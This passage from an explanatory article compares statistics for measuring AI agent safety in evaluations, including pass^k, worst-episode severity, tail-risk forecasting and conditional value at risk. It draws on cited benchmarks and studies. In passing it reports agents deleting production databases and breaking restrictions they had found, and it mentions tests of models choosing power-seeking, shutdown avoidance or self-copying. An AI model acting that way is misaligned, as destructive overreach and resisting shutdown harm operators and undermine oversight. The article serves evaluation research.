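An agent also passes if it stops to ask the user for a decision, as long as it has done nothing unsafe before then. An agent that responded to every request with a question would therefore score 100%. The group made passing easier on purpose, because it mainly wanted to know how often a model is unsafe, and asking is often the right response to a doubtful request. Simulating the user's answer and the rest of the job would have been a different and harder test. The judge did record whether the agent completed the task, but the group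 says this grading was coarser and had less human checking. A joint pass^5 for safety and completion from the same runs would therefore be less trustworthy than the safety figure.

The researchers also chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol handled badly. They began with 63 human-written tasks on which Sol acted unsafely in about two out of three runs. Language models then used these as examples to produce 47 more, on which Sol also had to act unsafely consistently. This makes sense for a benchmark, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. But it means we can't infer much from Astra's violations on 27.3% of the tasks about how often it would mishandle a typical office request. The true share could be far lower, since most requests to book a meeting involve no secret to protect. The selection also favors models whose weaknesses differ from Sol's, though Astra, which comes from the same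 company, still did best.

The results by type of work are more useful to an operator. When the request itself did not conflict with a rule, Astra was safe in all five runs on 27 of 28 tasks that involved organizing or editing files, but on only 40 of 61 involving messages, tickets or calendars. All four models showed the same pattern. A company could let such an agent tidy its folders and have a person check its messages, which is also the remedy available for agent D.

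On half of the tasks that Astra failed, it had found the relevant restriction and then violated it, so more searching would not have helped on those tasks.

### When the average hides changes between runs

A single round of tests can give a stable average without showing which tasks are safe. Jin and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.4 three times on 60 cases from SkillSafetyBench. The agent behaved unsafely in 25, 25 and 29 cases, an average of 43.9%, and the group reasonably concluded that the overall result did not depend on a lucky run.

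The results for particular kinds of risk varied more. Among the ten cases about protecting data and outputs, the number of unsafe runs rose from two to six and then stayed at six. Among the ten about poisoned knowledge sources and software components, it fell from four to one and then rose to three. Some cases must have switched between safe and unsafe, and further switches in opposite directions could have canceled out in the totals.

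The totals for the six kinds of risk are too coarse to show how many cases were safe all three times. They only limit the safety pass^3 to between 8% and 45%, and the average of 43.9% is compatible with either end of that range. The figure would be near the top if the agent had kept failing on largely the same cases, and a company could then look for what those cases have in common. A figure near the bottom would mean that almost every case went wrong at least once.

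### Objections to pass^k

Rupawalla states that the pass^k estimate is the probability that k fresh attempts all succeed only if the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Testers can come close to meeting these conditions by resetting everything between runs. Li and colleagues at Microsoft and several universities, for example, gave each Thinkingbox trial its own copy of the database so that one attempt could not leave changes behind for the next. The conditions may not hold in deployment. An agent may keep notes from earlier episodes and repeat a mistake, its developer may replace the model, and a shared cause such as a faulty tool can make many episodes go wrong together.

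This is a real limitation, but it affects any forecast from separate test runs, including one based on the mean violation rate. When k equals the number of runs, as in BARC-Bench, the score is also a count of the tasks in which every run succeeded safely, and that count is correct whether or not the runs were independent. Independence matters only when someone uses the count to predict the next five runs.

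A more serious objection is that most deployed agents receive a stream of different requests rather than the same task repeatedly. If the requests are independent draws from the same population as the test tasks, the chance of k clean episodes in a row is $(1-v)^k$, where $v$ is the mean violation rate, whether the violations are scattered or grouped. For five random tasks, both A and D have a 59% chance of a clean record, although their safety pass^5 is 50% and 90%. D's 90% is therefore far higher than its chance of handling five different requests without a violation.

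Some deployments do repeat the same task, however. An agent may run the same payroll job every month or handle the same kind of refund for thousands of customers. In τ-bench, the simulated customer words the request differently each time, so eight trials are more like eight customers with the same problem than one customer who comes back eight times. The distribution of violations also matters to a shop's customers. If the violations are concentrated in one kind of request, people who make that request are harmed every time, while everyone else is safe.

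Even when the work is varied, an operator can use repeated trials to learn whether withholding certain tasks would remove the risk, as with D. This is probably the best reason to measure safety pass^k in most deployments, and it doesn't require treating the score as a forecast.

The number k also determines, usually implicitly, how much unreliability a test allows. If an agent is safe in 95% of runs on every task, its safety pass^k is 86% with three trials, as in *AeroCopilotBench*, 66% with eight, as in Bank-World, and 36% with twenty, as in Thinkingbox. A headline score therefore cannot be interpreted without its k, and scores with different values of k cannot be compared.

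The ranking of models can also depend on k. On the Bank-World tasks with the simulated manager, Claude Opus 5.5 has a higher average pass rate than GPT-6.1 Sol but a lower pass^2, at 30% against 36%. Rupawalla treats the difference in their averages as inconclusive because there are only 25 tasks. In Thinkingbox, Astra ranks fifth by average pass rate but second by the number of tasks passed in all 20 trials.

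Any choice of k implies some tolerance for failure, including k = 1, which an average uses. If a task repeats, an operator can set k to the number of repetitions, such as 12 for a monthly payroll that has to go right all year. Otherwise, testers can publish the whole curve from k = 1 up to the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues plotted such curves for their coding agents. In the simpler of their two harnesses, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems on average, 49.1% in all five attempts and 76.2% in at least one. These figures show both how good the agent is and how much its results depend on luck.

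The main limitation of pass^k for safety is that it does not measure severity. B has the highest safety pass^5 of the four agents, at 95%, although it destroyed a database. One violation of severity 1 would have given it the same score. More repetitions would not correct this, because B's score could fall only if B broke rules more often, and A's score would still fall faster.

This may not matter where any violation is unacceptable. Li and colleagues at Scale AI argue that workplaces have virtually no tolerance for irreversible breaches. That description fits a leaked personnel decision much better than a badly worded ticket. Like the mean violation rate, pass^k saves testers from having to grade the harm.

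Testers can partly account for severity by counting only violations at or above a threshold. With a threshold of 100, B scores 95% and the other three agents score 100%, which puts B at the bottom. But B would get the same score whether its one accident had a severity of 100 or 100,000.

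## The worst episode

*Worst-episode severity* is the largest severity among the episodes observed. For N episodes, it is

$$s_{\max} = \max(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_N).$$

The worst episode's severity is 1 for A, 1,000 for B, 10 for C and 1 for D. Unlike safety pass^k, it would rise if B's accident had done more damage. It also differs between B and C, which have the same mean severity. Like the averages, it is the same for A and D.

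"The worst" can also mean two other things. The *expected worst in n episodes* is a forecast of how severe the worst episode will be over a stated amount of work. The *worst possible* episode depends mainly on what the agent can reach. At PocketOS, it included the loss of the production database once the stray token was on the machine, however harmless the agent's earlier work had been. An operator can make the worst possible episode less severe without changing the agent, for example by keeping development and production databases apart. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a provider that separated the two only after a coding agent had deleted production data.

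### More testing finds worse episodes

The worst harm observed can only stay the same or rise as testers run more episodes. If an action has probability $p$ in each episode and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ episodes is $1-(1-p)^n$. The table shows this for an agent that does harm of severity 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 and is otherwise harmless.

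| Episodes tested | Chance of seeing the severe action | Expected worst |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 632 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 993 |

If one company tests this agent for 100 episodes and another tests it for 5,000, there is a 90% chance that the first reports a worst-episode severity of zero and the second reports 1,000. A customer who compared the two reports would think they described different agents and would prefer the one that was tested less.

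Language models show the same effect when they answer a request many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. With one answer per request, at temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, at the usual temperature, it gave harmful help at least once on 74%. Llama also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few answers per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

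A clean record is therefore weak evidence when testing is limited. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a system that causes harm once in 1,000 prompts with one that causes harm once in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely for the first system as for the second, so it barely helps distinguish them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean risks are low, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources.

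Testers can compare agents fairly by cutting both sets of results to the same size. They imagine drawing $n$ of the $N$ episodes at random, take the worst of those, and average over all possible draws, much as for pass^k. With the severities sorted from smallest to largest, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(N)}$, the result is

$$\sum_{j=n}^{N} s_{(j)}\,\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

In a random draw of 20 of the 100 episodes, the harm in the worst episode averages about 0.9 for A and D, 200 for B and 10 for C. B's average is 200 because the draw has a 20% chance of including its one bad episode. This calculation only works for fewer episodes than the testers ran, but an operator usually wants to know about far more.

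### Extreme value theory

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, and engineers use it for problems such as the height of a flood wall. It starts from the distribution of a single episode. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that an episode has a severity of at most $x$. The worst of $n$ independent episodes is at most $x$ only if all of them are, so

$$P(s_{\max} \le x) = F(x)^n.$$

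For the agent in the table, $F(x)$ is 0.999 for every $x$ from zero up to just below 1,000, which gives the same percentages as before.

How fast the worst episode grows depends on how quickly large severities become rare. Suppose two agents each exceed severity 100 in one episode out of 100. Beyond that level, episodes become ten times rarer with every further 100 units of severity for the first agent, and with every tenfold increase in severity for the second. One episode in a million then exceeds 500 for the first agent and 1,000,000 for the second. Yet a test of 100 episodes could easily give similar results for both.

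For the first kind of tail, the mathematics is short. Measure severity in units such that the chance of exceeding $x$ is $e^{-x}$, and look at the distribution around $\log n$:

$$F(\log n + z)^n = \left(1 - \frac{e^{-z}}{n}\right)^n \to \exp(-e^{-z}).$$

The limit is the *Gumbel distribution*. Its shape doesn't depend on $n$, so running ten times as many episodes only moves the distribution up by $\log 10$, or about 2.3 units. The second agent's maximum approaches a *Fréchet distribution* and grows in proportion to the number of episodes. A third family, the *Weibull*, covers many cases in which severity has a ceiling, such as an agent whose bank card has a spending limit. Under fairly general conditions, these three are the only possible limits for suitably rescaled maxima (the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem).

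So testers could, in principle, fit a curve to the most severe episodes they saw and extend it to a much larger number of episodes. But most safety tests produce few severe episodes to fit. B has 99 episodes with a severity of zero and one with a severity of 1,000, and we can't tell from a curve fitted to those values whether the next accident would be worse.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get useful information from tests that produce no failures. The study, mostly by researchers at Anthropic, is about queries to language models, not agent episodes. A *query* is one input, and the model's answer either shows an unwanted behavior, such as giving instructions for a chemical weapon, or does not.

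The first step is to assign each query an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly drawn answer shows the behavior. A plain count of failures treats two queries the same if both produced a refusal in a test, even though one might lead to harmful instructions in one answer out of 50 and the other in one out of a billion.

Jones and colleagues forecast the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries. They approximate it with the level that one query in $n$ exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of the one-in-1,000 level, and they aim to predict rarer levels, such as the one-in-100,000 level.

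They then convert each probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which spreads out very small probabilities. If the scores have a tail of the Gumbel kind, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls along a straight line, $\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Since the share above the target level is $1/n$, the forecast score is

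$$\hat\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a},$$

and $p = \exp(-e^{-\hat\psi})$ turns it back into a probability.

In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the last two from extending the line.

| Share of queries above this level | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
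| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

No query in the test had more than about a 1% chance of causing harm, but among 100,000 queries the riskiest would probably have about a 20% chance.

Part of the reason to expect a straight line is an analogy with training. The error of language models falls in a regular way as developers train them for longer, and Jones and colleagues suggest that searching through more queries resembles training for longer. The analogy is plausible but doesn't prove that the line will be straight, so trust in the method depends on how accurate its predictions have been.

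### How accurate the forecasts are

For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%.

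The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, which is larger than the first figure suggests. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of these misses probably mattered little in practice, because the probabilities being forecast were usually tiny and forecasts differed from the truth by less than two percentage points on average. The probabilities were tiny because, to save computing time, this experiment measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence.

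A smaller experiment is more informative. The group drew 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The highest probability seen in the test, the equivalent of worst-episode severity, was off by a factor of three. In cases where the true worst-query risk rose above 50% after staying below it in the test, the forecast predicted the rise three times out of four. The observed maximum never did, because in these cases it was below 50% by definition.

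All these forecasts assume that the queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) distinguish two requirements in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*: the tail must stay straight all the way to the deployment level, and the test must contain the kinds of query that turn out to be riskiest. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the riskiest of 2,050 prompts was about 60 times as likely to produce an offensive first word as the method had forecast from 250 other prompts.

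These underestimates are striking because the method tends to overestimate when the tail is perfectly straight. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but on a logarithmic scale the highest score is on average rarer than that, so the line climbs too fast. This may explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. Their queries for each topic all came from one model following one set of instructions, so an entirely new kind of query was unlikely to appear later. Real users are more varied, so the results on their prompts are probably the better guide for deployment.

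When Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests without trying to trick anyone, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For the model Phi-4, one rewording raised it from about one in a million to 19%. They could still use 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk well for the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request must have had versions in both parts. This made the prediction much easier than one about unfamiliar requests.

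### From queries to episodes

For an agent, a task replaces the query and an episode replaces the answer. Each task has its own probability of leading to, for example, a deleted database, and testers could fit a line to the riskiest tasks in the same way. This would be useful because it would count near misses, which worst-episode severity leaves out. An agent that deletes the database in 2% of runs of one task already has a problem, even if it did no damage in a benchmark's five runs.

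The main obstacle is measuring those probabilities. Jones and colleagues could often calculate the probability of a fixed sentence in one step, but an agent can delete a database by countless routes, and its tools' responses affect which one it takes. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, note that even GPT-2, a small model, can write about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens, so nobody can add up the probabilities of all the harmful ones. Testers have to run the agent repeatedly. With five runs per task, the lowest estimate above zero is 20%, and nearly all tasks would come out at zero, where the score is undefined. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 episodes. Testers can reduce that number by dropping tasks that are clearly not among the riskiest, or by importance sampling, which makes failures artificially common and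 then corrects for it.

Jones and colleagues did test something closer to an agent's decisions. They wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average. But the researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in an open-ended situation.

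Schwarzer and Niekum were, to their knowledge, the first to use the method outside language models. Their agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps. A test of 96 layouts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 contains about three, so a forecast from the test usually misses the danger. They built the example to have this flaw, but a company whose test environment has no stray tokens is in a similar position. They then trained the agent until its worst cases followed the line, which cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and also reduced the worst losses. However, making an agent more predictable does not always make it safer. In a game where a language model had to protect a password, an early version of the training improved the forecast but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%.

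Even a perfect forecast of this kind gives only the probability of one chosen behavior on the riskiest task. Testers would have to assess severity separately, and the forecast does not show how often the behavior will happen overall. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, but about ten harmful answers should be expected. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer, and found that it can be high even when no single query is very risky.

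### Should testers report the maximum?

The argument for measuring worst-episode severity is that thousands of harmless episodes don't make up for one irreversible act, such as deleting a company's only database. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent with only benign failures may be preferable to a more capable one whose rare failures are irreversible. The maximum severity distinguishes two such agents and, unlike an average, can't be lowered by adding easy test tasks.

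However, this argument supports looking at the worst episode more than it supports ranking agents by it. A ranking would put carefully tested agents at a disadvantage, since extra episodes can make an agent's result worse but never better. It would also depend on luck. If B really deletes a database in 1% of episodes, a new test of 100 episodes would have a 37% chance of including no deletions, and B's score would then drop from 1,000 to zero. A single grading error can also set the score, and a judge that wrongly gives the top grade to one episode in 1,000 will almost certainly do so at least once in 5,000. Finally, where the scale has a top grade, agents soon tie. In the Princeton study, at least nine of the 15 agents committed a violation with the highest weight, so those agents would all have the same worst-episode severity.

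The worst episode is most useful as something to investigate. Testers can publish it with the number of episodes run and an account of what the agent did, so that operators can check whether the same thing could happen on their own systems. If an agent deletes a database in one test episode, that is a good reason to remove the access that made the deletion possible, whether the true rate of such deletions is one in 100 or one in 10,000.

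The rate does matter for deciding whether to use the agent at all. Yang and colleagues stress that a single rare run can be catastrophic, but they conclude that safe deployment depends on how often such runs happen rather than on whether they can happen. Worst-episode severity doesn't measure how often they happen, so an agent that deleted 50 databases in 100 episodes would get the same score as B.

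## The average of the worst episodes (conditional value at risk)

The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) of the worst 10% in a test of 100 episodes is the average of the ten largest severities. An agent that deleted 50 databases scores higher on this measure than agent B, which deleted one. The measure comes from finance, where people also call it expected shortfall, and it builds on an older measure called value at risk.

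The *value at risk* (VaR) of the worst share $a$ is the severity at the edge of that share. If $S$ is the severity of a random episode, it is the smallest severity that no more than a share $a$ of episodes exceed:

$$\text{VaR}_a = \min\{x : P(S > x) \le a\}.$$

CVaR averages this edge over every share from zero up to $a$, which gives the average severity inside the worst share:

$$\text{CVaR}_a = \frac{1}{a}\int_0^a \text{VaR}_t\,dt.$$

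With $N$ test episodes sorted from least to most severe, and $m = aN$ a whole number, the estimate is simply the mean of the $m$ worst:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=N-m+1}^{N} s_{(j)}.$$

| Agent | Mean severity | VaR of the worst 10% | CVaR of the worst 10% | Worst-episode severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

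B and C have the same mean severity, but B's CVaR is ten times as high. A and D still tie.

Depending on the share chosen, CVaR can equal either of two measures that testers already have: the mean severity at 100%, or the worst-episode severity at 1% of 100 episodes. B's CVaR is 10 for all episodes, 20 for the worst half, 100 for the worst tenth and 1,000 for the worst hundredth, while C's is always 10. B's figure of 100 averages one accident of severity 1,000 with nine harmless episodes, but a reader could easily mistake it for a series of moderate accidents.

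### Calculating and reading CVaR

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), introduced a way to find both measures at once:

$$\text{CVaR}_a = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{a}\,E\big[\max(S-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

If $\eta$ rises by a small amount, the first term grows by that amount and the second shrinks by $P(S>\eta)/a$ times that amount. Raising $\eta$ therefore lowers the sum as long as more than a share $a$ of episodes exceed it, so the sum is smallest at the VaR. At that point, the second term is the average amount by which the worst share $a$ of episodes exceeds the VaR, so the sum is the CVaR. For B and the worst 10%, the expression equals $100 + 0.9\eta$ for any $\eta$ between 0 and 1,000. Its minimum is 100, at $\eta = 0$.

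Rockafellar and Uryasev wanted to help investors choose portfolios. The formula lets investors adjust the portfolio and $\eta$ together, without first working out which outcomes belong to the worst share. Developers can use it the same way to train an agent for a low CVaR.

Papers often define CVaR more simply, as the average severity of all episodes at or above the VaR. This is correct if severities never tie, but in a safety test most of them tie at zero. B's VaR is zero and all 100 of its episodes are at or above zero, so the simple definition gives 10, the plain mean. Counting only the episodes strictly above the VaR gives 1,000. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) points out that CVaR is in general a weighted average of the VaR and the losses beyond it. For B, the weights are 90% on zero and 10% on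 1,000, so the correct CVaR is 100. Averaging the ten largest severities gives the same value without calculating the weights.

Another common source of confusion is that papers write the level in different ways. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), a study of simulated robots, uses CVaR₀.₁ for the CVaR of the worst 10%. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), a study of how language models answer sensitive questions, uses CVaR₀.₉₅ for the CVaR of the worst 5%. A reader used to the first notation would take CVaR₀.₉₅ to mean the average over the worst 95% of answers. For B, the CVaR of the worst 5% is 200, and that of the worst 95% is 10.5.

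### Coherence

A and B both have a VaR of zero. B's would still be zero if B had destroyed the records of every customer in the country, because VaR measures only the level of harm at which the worst share of episodes begins. This is the most obvious reason to prefer CVaR, and the literature on risk also has a more formal one.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure *coherent* if it has all of them. In terms of severity, they are:

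1. If one agent does at least as much harm as another in all circumstances, its risk is at least as high.
2. Doubling every severity doubles the risk.
3. Adding a fixed harm to every episode raises the risk by that amount.
4. The risk of two activities together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR has the first three properties but lacks the fourth, *subadditivity*. Suppose one agent prepares a company's invoices and another sends them. On any job, each agent has an independent 6% chance of doing harm of severity 100, and otherwise does none. The VaR of the worst 10% is zero for each agent, because fewer than 10% of its episodes do any harm. But the chance that at least one of them does harm is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6%, so the VaR of the whole job is 100, which is more than the sum of the two agents' separate VaRs.

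CVaR doesn't have this problem. Each agent's CVaR of the worst 10% is 0.06 × 100 / 0.1 = 60, and the CVaR for the whole job is about 104, less than the two agents' total of 120. If a shared cause always made both agents fail together, the CVaR for the whole job would be 120, so the sum is an upper limit however the failures are related.

This matters for agents because testers decide where one episode ends and the next begins. A developer using VaR could make the invoice job look harmless by testing its two halves as separate episodes. The CVaRs of the two halves, however, add up to at least the CVaR of the whole job.

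Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity re–examined*, found in theory and in simulations that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications. They concluded that coherence alone does not justify replacing it with a more complicated measure. But they studied financial markets, where prices move a little every day. An agent's severities are mostly zero with an occasional large jump, as in the invoice example, so violations of subadditivity are probably more common. Even where VaR is subadditive, it can't distinguish a lost file from a lost database. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, emphasize that CVaR is coherent and also measures the losses beyond VaR.

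### When CVaR adds nothing to an average

Many safety benchmarks score each episode only as 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. Let $p$ be the share of unsafe episodes. If $p$ is at most $a$, the worst share contains all the unsafe episodes, and they make up $p/a$ of it. If $p$ is larger than $a$, the worst share contains nothing else. Therefore

$$\text{CVaR}_a = \min\left(\frac{p}{a},\,1\right).$$

Anyone who knows the violation rate can calculate this CVaR, so it adds no information and can even lose some. If it averages the worst 10% of episodes, an agent that breaks a rule in 20% of episodes and one that does so in 80% both get a CVaR of 1. In the Princeton study, so would every agent with a compliance of 0.90 or less.

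Even when severity is graded, CVaR may rank agents in the same order as the average. If no more than a share $a$ of episodes do any harm, all the harm falls within the worst share $a$, and CVaR is the mean severity divided by $a$. This is true of A, B and D, whose CVaR of the worst 10% is ten times their mean severity, so both measures rank these three in the same order. CVaR separated B from C only because C does harm in more than 10% of its episodes.

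Suppose a fifth agent has ten accidents of severity 100 in 100 episodes. Its mean severity is 10 and its CVaR of the worst 10% is 100, the same as B's on both measures, although B had a single accident of severity 1,000. The CVaR of the worst 1% would distinguish them, because it is 100 for the fifth agent and 1,000 for B. To compare agents that seldom do harm, testers therefore have to choose a share smaller than the share of harmful episodes, and estimating the CVaR for such a small share takes far more testing.

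CVaR also can't correct for a compressed severity scale. With the Princeton weights, the CVaR of the worst 10% of episodes is 0.25 for A and 0.1 for B, so B again looks safer.

Since severities are never negative, the mean divided by $a$ is also the highest value that CVaR can take. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, use this to show that a limit on average harm only loosely limits the tail. If the average must stay below 25, the CVaR of the worst 10% can be anything up to 250. The bound also lets an operator guarantee that the CVaR of the worst 10% stays below 25 by keeping the mean below 2.5.

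### The worst tasks or the worst runs

"The worst 10%" can refer to tasks, to runs of one task, or to all episodes pooled. With the invented data, testers can calculate all three. For tasks, they average the severity of each task's five runs and take the two worst of the 20 tasks. For runs, they take the severity of the worst of the five runs on each task (the CVaR of the worst 20% of runs) and average it over the tasks.

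| Agent | Worst 10% of all episodes | Worst 10% of tasks | Worst run in five, averaged over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A and D tie when all the episodes are pooled. D is worse when the episodes are grouped by task, because its harm is concentrated in two tasks. A's harm is scattered, and it is worse when the episodes are grouped by run.

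The tail over tasks helps an operator decide which jobs to withhold. The tail over runs shows how much the result of a given job could vary. The pooled tail describes the worst part of an agent's work as a whole, if the mix of jobs in deployment is the same as in the test.

Averaging the runs of each task first also makes CVaR useful for benchmarks that score only 0 or 1, because each task then has a violation rate that can take values between 0 and 1. On the worst 10% of tasks, A breaks a rule in 20% of runs and D breaks one in every run.

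### Simulated robots with a harm budget

The use of CVaR in testing AI agents came from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program's learned way of choosing actions is called a *policy*, and one run of a policy is a *rollout*, which is similar to an episode.

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used CVaR in several ways. In one, they trained an algorithm several times and averaged the final performance of the worst runs, which shows how bad an agent a developer might get by training again. In another, they averaged the worst rollouts of a single finished policy, which is closer to what a user of the agent needs to know. They applied their set of reliability measures to five algorithms for controlling simulated bodies and four for playing Atari games, and found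 that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

Chan and colleagues average the episodes with the lowest rewards, so losing a game badly counts as a bad outcome even if it hurts nobody. To compare algorithms across games with different scoring, they also converted the results to ranks and averaged those. The ranks don't show how bad the worst rollouts were, since an algorithm can come last by a small or large margin. More recently, *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applied conditional value at risk to repeated rollouts of trained policies for defending computer networks.

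Tetteh and Fleming, at Iowa State University, measured something much closer to harm. Their simulated robots receive a *cost* for each step in which they break a safety rule, for example by touching a hazard or moving too fast. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and its total cost should stay within a limit of 25. Standard training methods apply this limit to the average across all episodes. Tetteh and Fleming also applied it to the CVaR of the worst 10%, which they estimated from 100 episodes after training. They called a policy *tail-safe* if its CVaR was within the limit.

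The study first tested five standard methods on three navigation tasks, in nine combinations. None was tail-safe, and the CVaR was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine, the mean cost also exceeded the budget, so only one was "safe on average". The table shows that combination, CPO on PointGoal1, with four other results from the study. HalfCheetah is a running robot with a speed limit. The return measures how well the robot did its task, on a scale that differs between tasks.

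| Task | Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 (navigation) | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 (navigation) | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |

On PointGoal1, CPO has less than half the mean cost of SAC-Lagrangian but a higher CVaR (139 against 116), so which method looks safer depends on the measure. Each CVaR estimate averages only ten episodes per training run, with three training runs per method, so the CVaR gap might not appear in a larger test. A higher CVaR for CPO is still plausible, because its cost is much more concentrated in its worst episodes.

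The ratio of CVaR to the mean shows how concentrated the cost is. When CVaR is the average of the worst 10% of episodes, the ratio is 1 if all episodes are equally costly and 10 if the worst tenth accounts for the entire cost. SAC-Lagrangian's worst tenth accounts for about a quarter of its cost on PointGoal1 and a fifth on HalfCheetah, where the agent speeds in a large share of episodes. CPO's worst tenth accounts for almost three quarters. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC's worst tenth accounts for practically all of its cost. The reported ratio there is 10.2, which must come from rounding the mean, because the ratio can't exceed 10 when costs are never negative.

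Tetteh and Fleming then asked when developers can bring the tail within the budget without making the robot useless. A robot can always lower its cost by doing less of its task, so they considered each CVaR alongside the return. On PointGoal1, they tried four families of stricter training methods, including some that penalized the tail directly. As the penalties grew, the return fell toward zero, but the CVaR stayed above about 130.

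The running and walking robots were easier. OQ-SAC, the pair's adaptation of an earlier method, was tail-safe in every training run on three of four such tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. It penalizes an action according to the worst quarter of its predicted costs. But a variant that used the average of all predicted costs was also tail-safe on both tasks where they tried it. Standard SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe too when they trained it to a mean budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25, with one run per task and setting. The arithmetic above helps explain this, because a low enough mean forces the tail down. On these tasks, developers could make the tail safe without training on it, though they still had to measure it to know that it was safe.

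Tetteh and Fleming propose that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe, and their typical return was high. On the navigation task PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and successful. This evidence is suggestive at best, because every task with a controllable tail involved running or walking and every task without one involved navigation. Some other difference between the two groups could be responsible.

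A small experiment that varied the number of hazards for a simulated robot on PointGoal1 shows why the rate of safe episodes isn't enough. With one hazard, 90% of episodes stayed within the budget and the CVaR of the worst 10% was 41. With two hazards, 94% stayed within it, but the CVaR was 116. As with A and B, the second policy exceeded the budget less often but did much more harm when it did. Each policy came from a single training run, so the results are only weak evidence about the effect of hazards, but the two measures rank these two policies in opposite order.

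The tested robots always take the same action in the same situation, and each navigation episode has a new layout. The tail in those tests therefore comes from differences between layouts. It corresponds to an AI agent's tail over tasks, and doesn't measure how much the agent's behavior might vary when it gets the same task twice.

Keswani and colleagues raise the penalty on cost whenever the CVaR of recent episodes exceeds the budget, but their main results give only the mean cost, which doesn't always show whether the CVaR stayed within budget. On HalfCheetah, the mean is 0.00, so the CVaR must be close to zero as well. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the mean is 3.57. That is far below the budget of 25, but the CVaR of the worst 10% could still be as high as 35.7.

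### Prompts with the worst answers

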